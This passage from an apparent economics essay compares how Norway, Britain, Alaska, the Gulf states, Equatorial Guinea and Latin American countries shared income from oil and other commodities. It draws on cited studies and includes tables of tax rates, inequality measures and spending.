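Parliament set up the fund in 1990, but the state was short of money and made its first deposit only in 1996. Since then all the state's oil income has gone into it. In 2001 parliament agreed to spend each year only the fund's expected return after inflation. It estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Governments may spend more in a recession. The fund invests only abroad, which limits how much oil money pushes up prices at home and stops ministers from steering investment towards favoured Norwegian companies.

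The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or roughly $2.5 trillion at the exchange rate in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Norway had 5.63 million residents in the spring, according to Statistics Norway's *Population*, so the fund comes to about 3.9 million kroner, or $435,000, per resident. Residents cannot withdraw this money. Three per cent of the fund is 660 billion kroner a year, or about 117,000 kroner per resident, and it reaches them as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes.

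Only about a quarter of the fund's value is oil money. By June 2026 the state had paid in 6,285 billion kroner and taken out 687 billion, according to *The investments*, a half-year report from Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. The investments had earned 15,210 billion, and a weaker krone accounted for most of the remaining value. Technology companies make up 32% of the fund's shares, so Norwegians already receive part of the AI boom's profits through a public fund.

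### The half that leaked

Norway meant the state to collect the entire oil rent, but it probably got less than half between 2000 and 2019. *The Long Norwegian Boom* (Mork 2022) compares Norway's mainland economy, which excludes offshore oil and ocean shipping, with Sweden's. At fixed prices, output per person was almost the same in both countries throughout. But Norwegian firms could charge far more for what they produced, so at current prices mainland output per person was 38% above Sweden's in 2009 and still 25% above it in 2019.

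Oil companies caused this by buying nearly everything in Norway, from platforms and ships to legal advice and hotel rooms. Until the 1980s the government had made them buy Norwegian where possible, and they kept doing so after it relaxed the rules. Their orders drove up suppliers' prices, but lower taxes offset most of the increase. If a shipyard charged an extra 100, the oil company's tax bill fell by 78, so it had little reason to look abroad for a cheaper yard.

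Mork values the mainland's lead over Sweden at about 90,000 kroner per person a year, in 2019 prices. The state put about 67,000 kroner per person a year into the fund. He admits these estimates are crude. They are based on the assumption that oil caused Norway's entire lead, and they overstate what households gained because Norwegian shop prices also rose by 15% to 20% relative to Swedish ones.

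Still, the leak meant that much of Norway's oil income spread through wages, which normally carry little of it. Hourly pay on the mainland rose from 88% of the Swedish level in 1993 to 110% in 2009–2010. Between 1993 and 2019 it grew by 2.5% a year after consumer inflation, while productivity grew by 1.6%. Over the same years, a typical American worker's pay grew more slowly than productivity.

This depended on skills Norway already had. Its fishermen and sailors knew the sea, its schools and universities could train engineers, and failing herring catches had left many workers looking for new work. It may also be temporary. Wages are hard to cut, and Mork expects a painful adjustment when the oil companies stop ordering.

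### Britain spends the money

Britain and Norway drew a line through the North Sea in 1965, and the geology was similar on both sides. The British state's legal claim to its oil was just as early as Norway's. A 1934 law gave the Crown all the oil under British soil, and a 1964 law extended this to the continental shelf. In the 1970s, Labour governments also set up much the same policies and institutions as Norway. They introduced a petroleum revenue tax in 1975 and, the next year, created a state company, the British National Oil Corporation, with the right to buy up to 51% of the oil at market price.

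Tony Benn, the energy secretary, also wanted a separate oil fund. The Treasury opposed it, and the government decided against it in a 1978 white paper. Margaret Thatcher's government then sold the state's oil interests, floating the corporation's production business as Britoil in 1982 and selling the last of the state's large holding in BP by 1987.

British taxes were high at first. In the early 1980s, royalties and taxes together could take almost 90% of an extra pound of profit from an established field. The large difference from Norway came later, when Britain exempted fields approved after March 1993 from its petroleum revenue tax.

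| Year | Britain, headline rate on newer fields | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 33% | 78% |
| 2002 | 40% | 78% |
| 2006 | 50% | 78% |
| 2011 | 62% | 78% |
| 2016 | 40% | 78% |
| 2022 | 65% | 78% |
| 2024 | 78% | 78% |

Britain's tax rate on oil profits reached Norway's in November 2024, when most of Britain's oil was gone. In 2015 Keith Myers and David Manley of the Natural Resource Governance Institute calculated that Norway's government had received about $30 for each barrel and Britain's about $11. If Britain had received as much per barrel as Norway, it would have collected some £400 billion more. Tax does not explain all of that gap, because Britain pumped more of its oil when prices were low, many of its later fields were small and expensive, and Norway's figure includes the profits on the state's own stakes.

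Estimates of what a British fund would have held vary widely. John Hawksworth of PricewaterhouseCoopers put it at £450 billion in 2008, and Sukhdev Johal, a professor of accounting, has suggested as much as £850 billion. Any estimate depends heavily on the assumed return, because the largest receipts came early. A pound saved in 1985 would have grown to £4.80 by 2025 at 4% a year after inflation, but only to £2.20 at 2%.

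Even a British fund of £450 billion would have held only about £7,300 per person in 2008, when Norway's fund held roughly £47,000 per person. The two countries have produced comparable amounts of oil and gas, but Britain has more than ten times as many people. Much of the contrast between them would have remained however well Britain had managed its share.

Spending the money can reasonably be defended. Receipts peaked at about £12 billion in 1984–1985, when the government was borrowing and more than three million people were out of work. Putting money into a fund while borrowing the same amount makes a country richer only if the fund earns more than the interest on the debt. Saving would also have taken money from people in the 1980s to benefit their grandchildren, who would probably be richer anyway. After the government lifted controls on moving money abroad in 1979, British investors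 and pension funds bought foreign assets on a large scale, so the country still accumulated some of the wealth that a fund would have held.

But those assets belonged to people with savings or good pensions. Public investment fell during the 1980s, so the state did not put the oil money into roads and schools either. The basic rate of income tax fell from 33% to 25% between 1979 and 1988, and the top rate on earnings from 83% to 40%. Oil revenue went into the general budget, so nobody can show whether it paid for tax cuts or for unemployment benefits. Britain's Gini for household income rose from about 0.25 in 1979 to 0.34 in 1990, while oil receipts were at their height. One study that Mork cites found signs that oil had also reduced manufacturing employment in Britain, as a strong currency made exports more expensive, but found no such signs in Norway.

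The Shetland Islands, where pipelines from the northern fields come ashore, were one part of Britain that did save. Their council obtained special powers from Parliament in 1974 and made the oil companies pay for the disturbance. A local trust invested the money, and by the 2020s it held several hundred million pounds for about 23,000 islanders.

### Alaska pays its residents

When Alaska became a state in 1959, the federal government let it choose about 100 million acres of land, on condition that the state kept the mineral rights. The land it chose included Prudhoe Bay. Alaska Natives had never given up their own claims to the land, and Congress settled those claims in 1971 by giving them 44 million acres and almost $1 billion, partly to clear the way for an oil pipeline.

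In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling leases, several times the state's annual budget, and legislators soon spent it. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least 25% of royalties and similar mineral income must now go into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. The rest of that income and all the oil taxes remained available for the budget. With so much oil revenue coming in, Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980.

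The amendment made no mention of a dividend. A 1980 law created one that paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, and in 1982 every resident of at least six months received $1,000. Children receive the same as adults. The formula adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21% of the total and gives half of that to residents. With *Y* for the five-year total and *N* for the number of people paid, each dividend is

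0.105 × *Y* / *N*.

Averaging over five years keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the payment. Between 1982 and 2015 the smallest dividend was $331, in 1984, and the largest was $2,072, in 2015.

Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. Berman later found that it reduced the poverty rate among rural Alaska Natives from 28% to about 22%. These figures come from subtracting the dividend from people's incomes and counting how many more would be poor. This method is reasonable only if people would have earned about the same without the dividend.

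Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether the dividend makes people work less. Every Alaskan gets it, so they compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states chosen to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education between 1977 and 1981. For employment, those states were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If Alaska diverged from this average after 1982, the dividend might be the reason. To see how often such a gap arises by chance, they repeated the exercise 1,836 times with other states and other starting years.

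| Outcome, average 1982–2014 | Level before the dividend | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 16 or over with a job | 63.9% | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people aged 16 or over working part-time | 10.3% | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 |

About as many Alaskans had jobs as would have otherwise, but 17% more worked part-time. Married women accounted for much of this increase, as the share of them working part-time rose by 3.5 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours and others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working, but the data can't be used to tell how many did each.

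Studies of Swedish lottery winners suggest that a windfall this size should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that Alaskans spent their dividends locally, creating jobs that offset the loss. Their evidence fits this explanation, because signs of reduced work appear in industries that sell outside Alaska but hardly at all in shops, restaurants and other local services. The confidence interval for employment still includes a fall of 1.7 points, however, so the study rules out a collapse in work but not a modest decline. The dividend also came to about $3,900 a year for an average family, so the study offers little evidence of what people would do with an income they could live on.

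### How the dividend shrank

Oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016, and Alaska had no income tax or state sales tax to fall back on. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former senators sued, arguing that the formula was law and the governor could not veto it.

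Alaska's Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in 2017, finding that the 1976 amendment protected the fund's principal but not its income. The constitution otherwise forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a purpose in advance. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor may veto it. In 2018 legislators began taking a set percentage of the fund's value each year to run the government, so the dividend now competes with schools and roads for the same money.

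The formula is still law, but the legislature has paid less than the formula prescribes every year since 2016, according to *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026). Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, estimates that the formula would have produced a dividend of $2,910 in 2019, when Alaskans received $1,606.

In October 2026 Alaska began paying nearly 600,000 people a dividend of $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, 44 years earlier, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since. The dividend formula would have produced $1,000 if the fund had earned an average of $1.1 billion a year, about 1% of the $91.9 billion it now holds. If the fund had earned an average of $4 billion, each person would have received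 $3,500.

The fund itself is thriving. It sent $3.8 billion to the state in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Payments of $1,200 to 600,000 people would use less than a fifth of that. The rest still benefits Alaskans through public services and lower taxes, but the people who gain most are different. A family of four that loses $10,000 in dividends gives up a fifth of its income if it earns $50,000 and a fiftieth if it earns $500,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would take much more from the family earning $500,000, so wealthy Alaskans have good reason to prefer the smaller dividend.

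Keithley also measured how far the dividend works like wider ownership. Between 2010 and 2024, the richest tenth of Alaskan households got 9.5% of their income from interest, dividends, rents and royalties, and the other nine-tenths got 3.2%. Counting the Permanent Fund dividend raises these figures to 10.5% and 7.1%. If the state had followed its dividend formula from 2016, they would have been 11.2% and 9.5%, narrowing the gap from 6.3 percentage points to 1.7.

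### Did good institutions come first?

Norway was already rich, equal and democratic when it found oil, with strong unions and an honest civil service. Perhaps a country like that would have shared any windfall, with or without a fund. Economists who study why oil ruins some countries mostly agree that institutions matter more than funds.

Norway's spending rule is good evidence for this view. It rests on a political agreement without constitutional protection, so any parliament could drop it by a simple majority. None has done so in 25 years. Alaska's dividend had a formula in law and a yearly cheque that voters could see, yet it lost most of its value within a decade of the first veto. Alberta, in Canada, started an oil fund in the same year as Alaska, but its government cut the deposits in the 1980s and stopped them in 1987. The fund held only around C$30 billion in 2025.

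But institutions cannot be the whole explanation. Britain in 1975 was an older democracy than Norway, with powerful unions and a fairly equal distribution of income. Its government considered a fund but decided against it, and saved none of its oil revenue. Alaska voted for a fund after only 17 years as a state, and it had nothing like Norway's welfare state or Labour Party.

Alaska also offers a rough before-and-after comparison. The state spent $900 million in a few years when no rule stopped it. Then, with much the same politicians, it kept all of the principal for half a century once the constitution required it to. Voters' attitudes deserve part of the credit, since they had to want the rule to pass it. But the rule still bound legislators long after the mood of 1976 had passed. When oil revenue collapsed, they cut the dividend, which the rule did not protect, rather than spend the principal.

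In both places, the public's claim on the oil affected how the income was divided more than the fund did, because ownership and taxes determined how much the companies could keep. Norway had been taxing and spending oil income for about twenty years before it made the first deposit into its fund.

Fear of revolution is also part of the objection. Norway's elite conceded the eight-hour day and other reforms when it feared revolution after 1917, so some, though not most, of the equality that Norway had before oil was not won peacefully. Norwegian men had the vote from 1898 and women from 1913, before the Russian Revolution, and unions and employers signed their basic agreement in 1935, a decade after the fear had faded.

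## Oil under unelected governments: the Gulf states and Equatorial Guinea

Unlike Norwegians, Saudis and Qataris could not vote out a government that wasted their oil money. Kuwaitis elected a parliament but not their government, and Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, had taken power in a coup before anyone found oil there. The Gulf monarchies still spent heavily on their citizens, while Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept most of the money.

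### A government that lives on rent

Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the theory of the rentier state to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. In a rentier state, the government receives large payments from abroad, usually for oil. Most governments rely on taxes, which gives taxpayers bargaining power. A government that sells oil can tax lightly or not at all, which leaves its people with less of that power. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation". Oil provided about nine-tenths of the Saudi government's revenue in 2010, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2011).

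An oil field also needs few workers, so the ruler has less to gain from a healthy and educated population. Suppose a government spends 100 on schools, which eventually add 700 to the country's output. A government that taxes output at 20% gets back 140, while one that lives on oil and taxes nothing gets back nothing, although the country gains just as much. Educated people may also be harder to rule, and oil money pays for the soldiers who control them. Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" apply the same reasoning to AI.

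Even a few workers can matter a great deal if they pump the oil. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's oil exports, and the monarchy fell within months.

Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare* that scholars have used the theory to reach opposite conclusions about what rulers do with the money. Some expect rulers to buy the population's loyalty with generous services, and others expect them to ignore the population and steal.

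### Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea's income per head was $330 before companies found oil in 1991. By 2012 it had reached $24,304, according to Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven*. That figure includes the oil companies' profits, so the country's own income was lower, but the state still had far more money than its neighbours.

In 2011 Equatorial Guinea's government spent 3% of its budget on education, less than 2% on health and 82% on large infrastructure projects. In 2012, 42% of children of primary-school age were not in school. Over half the population had no safe drinking water nearby, and access had not improved since 1995. The reported rate of tuberculosis vaccination among infants fell from 99% in 1997 to 35% in 2015. The country's data are of poor quality, but they also show some progress, with deaths in childbirth falling by about two-thirds between 1995 and 2015.

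Some of the construction, including roads and ports, was useful. But Human Rights Watch found evidence that the president, his family and senior officials had stakes in companies that won public construction contracts. The president's eldest son spent more than $300 million on luxuries between 2004 and 2011, according to US Justice Department lawyers quoted in BloombergQuint's *A Tiny Tyranny in Equatorial Guinea Sustained by Oil Riches*. He says he earned his fortune legally. A French court convicted him in 2017 of laundering embezzled public money, and France's highest court upheld the verdict in 2021.

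Lack of money cannot explain these results, because Oman received about as much per person from its resources.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per person, 1995–2014 | slightly over $8,000 | slightly over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

### Why Oman's rulers changed course

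Oman had been heading the same way. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found oil there in the 1960s, thought schools produced rebels. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

An insurgency in Oman's southern province of Dhofar turned openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to overthrow every monarchy in the Gulf. Its main grievance was that Omanis remained poor while oil made their neighbours rich. When a second group attacked army positions outside Dhofar in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He used oil revenue to pay for these services and to keep expanding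 the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog conclude from British archives that Qaboos and his advisers spent the oil money to prevent a revolution. Oman alone can't prove this, because it had a new ruler and growing oil income at the same time. Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world before and after an organised movement threatened to take over the central government. In oil-rich countries, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would have been without the threat. Oil-poor countries showed no consistent improvement, and neither did oil-rich countries facing separatists, whom governments usually fight rather than try to win over.

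This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about the British elite, except that oil rulers have less need to offer the vote. They can answer a threat with money for decades, because the money keeps coming and they don't have to tax the rich to get it.

### Why the Gulf monarchies share

Fear is only part of the explanation. The Gulf states also have few citizens relative to their oil income, so a ruler can make every citizen comfortable and still be enormously rich. Kuwait, for example, had 1.57 million citizens at the end of 2024.

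Older bargains also influenced how Gulf rulers shared oil money. Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family lived partly on taxes from pearl merchants, who could take their boats elsewhere. When some left for Bahrain in 1910 over new taxes, the ruler had to persuade them to return. In 1938 the merchants set up an elected council, which tried to take control of the oil payments and lasted about six months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that after oil made the family rich, the merchants gave up their claim to a role in government in return for a share of the wealth. Ruling families also divided ministries among their relatives and paid tribal leaders for their loyalty, so they had to share the money fairly widely.

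Foreign protection could push rulers to spend on their people or reduce the pressure to do so. Britain pressed Oman's sultans to build schools. An American-led coalition restored Kuwait's ruling family after Iraq invaded in 1990, and a ruler whom foreign troops will rescue has less reason to please the population.

Kuwaiti citizens have free schools and health care, and about four in five of those with jobs work for the state. In early 2011 the emir gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic food for over a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. Qatar gives its citizens free electricity and water. Petrol cost 16 US cents a litre in Saudi Arabia in 2010, 23 in Kuwait and 30 in Qatar, according to the IMF's *Saudi Arabia* (2011), while the world wholesale price was 85 cents in early 2011. At those prices, a Saudi who burned 2,000 litres a year received a subsidy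 of nearly $1,400. Cheap fuel is a poor way to share, though, because the people who burn the most fuel get the most money, and those without cars get nothing directly.

### Saudi Arabia in 2011

Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, lost power on 11 February 2011, less than a month after Tunisia's president did. Twelve days later King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced a package of benefits, including a 15% pay rise for state employees. Activists called for a day of protest on 11 March, but the security forces prevented it. The following week the king sent 1,200 troops to help Bahrain's royal family against protesters there, and on 18 March he announced a second, much larger package.

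The IMF estimated the cost of both at about 400 billion riyals ($110 billion), or 19% of that year's national output. Press estimates reached about $130 billion.

| Main items | Cost in billions of riyals |
|---|---|
| 500,000 homes, built over several years | 250 |
| New capital for state lenders, mostly for housing | 60 |
| A bonus of two months' pay for public employees | 32 |
| New and larger hospitals | 16 |
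| A higher minimum wage for government workers | 10 in 2011 |
| 60,000 new jobs at the Interior Ministry, which runs the police | 2.2 a year |

The king also promised the unemployed 2,000 riyals a month and gave money to religious bodies. Arab News reported that he banned the media from criticising religious leaders.

Activists had instead asked for more civil liberties, less corruption and limits on the monarchy's power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The king created an anti-corruption commission but ignored the calls for political reform. In September he announced that women could vote and stand in later elections for municipal councils, which had little power.

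Saudi Arabia had needed houses and jobs for years, and oil prices were high, so the government might have spent some of this money anyway. Officials described the spending as part of a long-standing development plan, but the timing and the police jobs suggest that the government acted out of fear. The Carnegie Endowment judged the government secure, and Saudi activists were not openly trying to overthrow it, so the opposition alone hardly meets Rasmussen and Knutsen's test for a credible threat. But the king had just watched two governments fall within a month. The packages are best classed as concessions to a credible threat that came mostly from abroad, as it had in Norway after 1917.

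The packages were also cheap for the king. The IMF's projections imply that Saudi oil revenue would grow by about $70 billion in 2011, while the packages would cost about $31 billion that year. The Norwegian elite in 1919 had no such income and had to accept a shorter working day in its own factories.

When oil prices collapsed after 2014, the Saudi government cut fuel subsidies and, for a time, public employees' bonuses. It introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. The tax did not bring an elected parliament, so taxation does not necessarily lead to representation, at least not quickly.

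### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The "resource curse" is the claim that natural wealth damages a country's economy or politics. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed the research on the political claim and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960. From 1960 to 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

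Comparing countries with each other can't show that oil caused their political differences. Saudi Arabia and Portugal, for example, differ in many ways besides oil, some of which could explain their politics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that went back as far as 1800. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

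Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s but a pronounced one from about 1980, so both sides were partly right. Because no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, much of the long series contains little information about oil. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the fields or forced better contracts. If oil strengthens rulers by paying them directly, the effect should appear only after those changes.

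They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for drawing conclusions from the history of resource-rich countries alone. Most of those countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy. To judge what oil did, a study needs to compare the two groups.

Another difficulty is that Haber and Menaldo measured changes in oil wealth, while most of the claims are about its level. A ruler may gain little from one good year for oil, but twenty good years can pay for a loyal army and a large public payroll. Ross reports that studies testing both find that high levels of oil wealth hinder democracy, while short-term increases have no consistent effect.

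Countries with declining oil production provide a different test. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of this may reflect a wider trend, since much of the world was becoming more democratic in these decades, but the countries also became more democratic relative to other oil producers, starting just after the peak. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts. This design can show that politics changed when production did, but it can't rule out that something else changed in the same years.

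Smith and Waldner are still unconvinced, arguing that any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that even there the data mislead. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, they argue that a data set of existing countries leaves out those that did not survive. Oil may have helped places like Qatar remain independent instead of being absorbed by a larger neighbour. Each then counts as another oil state without democracy, while similar sheikhdoms without oil are missing from the comparison.

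Oil has probably helped autocrats since the 1970s, but perhaps not everywhere. The Arabian monarchies have some of the highest oil incomes per citizen, so the effect may be strong only where a government hardly needs its people. But these neighbours are also alike in other ways that could explain the pattern, and they are too few and too similar for us to tell which explanation is right.

People can become richer without gaining political power. Brock Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that major resource discoveries since 1950 had, on average, raised income and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions.

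### Who counts as a citizen

The Gulf states look less generous to the foreigners who do most of the work. In 2020, foreigners made up 95% of the workforce in Qatar and 76% in Saudi Arabia, the lowest share in the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), according to Statista's *Distribution of the Gulf Cooperation Council countries workforce in 2020, by nationality* (2022). In 2024, they were 68% of all residents in Kuwait and 44% in Saudi Arabia, according to the Gulf Research Center's *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries* (2026).

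As the Migration Policy Institute explains, the Gulf states had to define who was entitled to a share of the oil money, and they did so mostly by descent. Dividing a fixed sum among citizens only, rather than all residents, would give each recipient 3.1 times as much in Kuwait and 1.8 times as much in Saudi Arabia.

Many migrants earn more than they could at home, and between 2000 and 2010 they sent about $194 billion out of Saudi Arabia. But they are paid for their labour and have no claim on the oil. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's visa has traditionally depended on one employer, who could block a move to a better job. Qatar and some of its neighbours have loosened these rules. Migrants could be badly needed and still have little bargaining power, like the eastern European peasants after the Black Death. Governments could also deport strikers.

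Rulers who do not depend on their citizens' work or taxes have sometimes been generous with money, but they have rarely given up power, and they can change who counts as a citizen. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024. His government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had received it through marriage.

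## Latin America's commodity boom, 2000 to 2014

Latin American governments also received a lot of resource income after 2000, but nearly all of them had to win elections. China's growth helped push the price of copper from about $1,800 a tonne in 2000 to $8,800 in 2011, and oil, iron ore and soybean prices rose steeply too. In household surveys from these years, inequality fell across almost the whole region, without a revolution or a mass-mobilisation war.

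An earlier commodity boom, from 1870 to 1913, increased inequality instead. *Latin American Inequality* argues that the region was not especially unequal before then. Landowners and merchants ran most of its governments during that boom, and few people could vote.

### How far inequality fell

*Deconstructing the Decline in Inequality in Latin America* (Lustig, Lopez-Calva and Ortiz-Juarez, 2013) found that the Gini coefficient for household income per person fell in 16 of the 17 countries with comparable data. The regional average fell from 0.548 in the late 1990s to 0.488 in the late 2000s. The share of people living on less than $4 a day fell from 41.5% to 29.6%. On average, 43% of the fall in poverty came from lower inequality rather than growth.

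The figures from 2014 onwards in this table come from the *Social Panorama of Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) by ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region. The 2002 figures are approximate.

| | About 2002 | 2014 | Lowest year listed | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 0.61 | 0.471 | 0.417 (2021) | 0.436 (2023) |
| Brazil | 0.57 | 0.514 | 0.504 (2024) | 0.504 (2024) |
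| El Salvador | 0.51 | 0.434 | 0.406 (2019 and 2021) | 0.414 (2023) |

Brazil changed its survey, so its 2024 figure is comparable with the new survey's 0.538 in 2019 but not with the figure for 2014.

Bolivia sells natural gas and metals, and Brazil sells iron ore, soybeans and oil. El Salvador has little of these and imports its fuel, yet its Gini fell by more than Brazil's. High commodity prices therefore can't be the only cause of falling inequality. Salvadorans instead received large sums from relatives working in the United States, and this money seems to have made incomes more equal.

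Inequality fell in countries that grew quickly, such as Peru and Chile, and in slower-growing ones, such as Mexico and Brazil. It fell under both left-wing and centre-right governments.

### Pay, transfers and pensions

To find out which kinds of income affected inequality, economists replace one part of people's income at a time. They start with incomes from 2000, substitute hourly pay from 2010, and recalculate the Gini. Then they do the same with transfers, pensions and so on. The order of the replacements affects the result, so they try every order and take the average. João Pedro Azevedo and colleagues used this method on 14 countries, and Lustig and colleagues got similar results with a different one.

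| Part of the fall in the Gini that came from | Azevedo and colleagues | Lustig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 45% (hourly pay only) | 39% (all labour income) |
| Government transfers | 14% | 13% |
| Pensions | 7% | 13% |

Azevedo and colleagues attribute the remaining third to changes such as more people having jobs and families having fewer children. Governments paid some pensions to old people who had never contributed. Those pensions were really transfers, so the 14% attributed to transfers is probably too low.

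Hourly pay became more equal mainly because the wage advantage from education shrank. Rodríguez-Castelán, López-Calva and colleagues (2022) found in *Wage inequality in the developing world* that wage inequality fell in every country they studied, as the lowest-paid workers got the largest raises.

One likely reason is that governments had expanded schooling in the 1990s, so educated workers were less scarce. But more schooling does not always make pay more equal. Suppose nine workers earn 10 each and one graduate earns 30, which gives a Gini of 0.15. If three of the nine get degrees and graduates still earn 30, the Gini rises to 0.27. If the new graduates push all graduates' pay down to 15, it falls to 0.10. Inequality fell in Latin America because the wage advantage of educated workers shrank enough to outweigh the increase in their number.

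Employers may also have wanted fewer skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, and the boom could have contributed by creating jobs in construction and services. Some economists suspect that colleges were admitting weaker students and teaching them less. Lustig and colleagues conclude that nobody has settled how much each cause mattered.

Higher minimum wages are another possible cause, but neither calculation measures their effect separately. It is counted as higher pay, and in Brazil also as higher pensions, because the constitution bars basic pensions below the minimum wage. Brazil's minimum wage more than doubled after inflation between 1996 and 2018. Using a model of the country's labour market, Niklas Engbom and Christian Moser estimated that this increase explains 45% of the fall in earnings inequality over that period. The estimate does not cover the whole fall in household inequality,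 and Brazil raised its minimum wage more than most of its neighbours did.

### Bolsa Família

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, created Bolsa Família in 2003 by merging four smaller programmes, most of which his centre-right predecessor had started. It paid poor families monthly, usually through the mother. Children had to attend school and get vaccinated, and pregnant women had to go for check-ups. By 2013 it reached about 14 million families, who made up roughly a quarter of Brazil's population. The average payment was about 150 reais ($70) a month, and the programme cost only about 0.5% of GDP.

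A small transfer can matter to the poor because they have so little income. The poorest fifth of Latin American households receive about 4% of all income and the richest fifth 54%, according to the World Bank's *Regional Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025). Moving 0.5% of all income from the richest fifth to the poorest would raise the income of the poorest fifth by an eighth and lower the income of the richest fifth by less than 1%.

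Bolsa Família explains only a small part of Brazil's fall in inequality, most of which came from wages and pensions. One estimate attributes 49% of the fall between 2001 and 2007 to public transfers, but this includes pensions, on which Brazil spent roughly twenty times as much as on Bolsa Família. Researchers at Ipea, a Brazilian government institute, later attributed about a tenth of the fall between 2001 and 2015 to Bolsa Família itself, which is a lot for a programme that cost half a per cent of GDP.

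### Elections and unrest

The region's economies also grew in the 1990s, when inequality was rising, so growth alone does not explain why governments shared the windfall. A World Economic Forum article (2017) suggests they did so because the boom gave them more revenue, democracy made parties compete for poor people's votes, and social movements made inequality a political issue.

Bolivia's social movements used protests as well as votes. In October 2003 security forces killed about 60 people during protests over plans to export gas, and the president fled the country. Congress sharply raised taxes on gas in May 2005 under a credible threat of more unrest, and further protests brought down the next president a few weeks later. Evo Morales won the election that December and used the army to occupy the gas fields while he renegotiated the companies' contracts. Part of the gas revenue went to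 a new pension for everyone aged 60 or over.

Argentina is also a doubtful case of sharing without violence. More than 30 people died in riots that drove out its president in December 2001. Within months, the next government was paying a monthly benefit to about two million unemployed heads of households.

Brazil is a much clearer example of peaceful sharing. Lula won the 2002 election after promising investors that he would honour existing contracts and keep the budget under control. Brazil faced no serious prospect of a revolution, and the Cold War had been over for a decade, so the country's rich had no foreign revolution to fear either. Congress passed the main programmes and minimum-wage rises by ordinary votes.

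### The incomes that surveys miss

All the Gini figures so far come from household surveys, which miss much of the income of the rich. Few very rich people take part, and those who do often leave out profits, dividends and interest. In *The Decline in Inequality in Latin America*, López-Calva and Lustig accept this but argue that changes among everyone else still matter.

Souza, Medeiros and Castro (2015) added income-tax returns and national accounts to the Brazilian surveys. They found that inequality was higher than the surveys indicated and did not fall between 2006 and 2012. *Income inequality growth and elite taxation in Brasil* combines similar sources over a longer period and finds a small change in the distribution of pre-tax income.

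| Share of income in Brazil | 2001 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 54.6% | 53.0% |
| Middle 40% | 34.8% | 34.4% |
| Poorest 50% | 10.6% | 12.6% |

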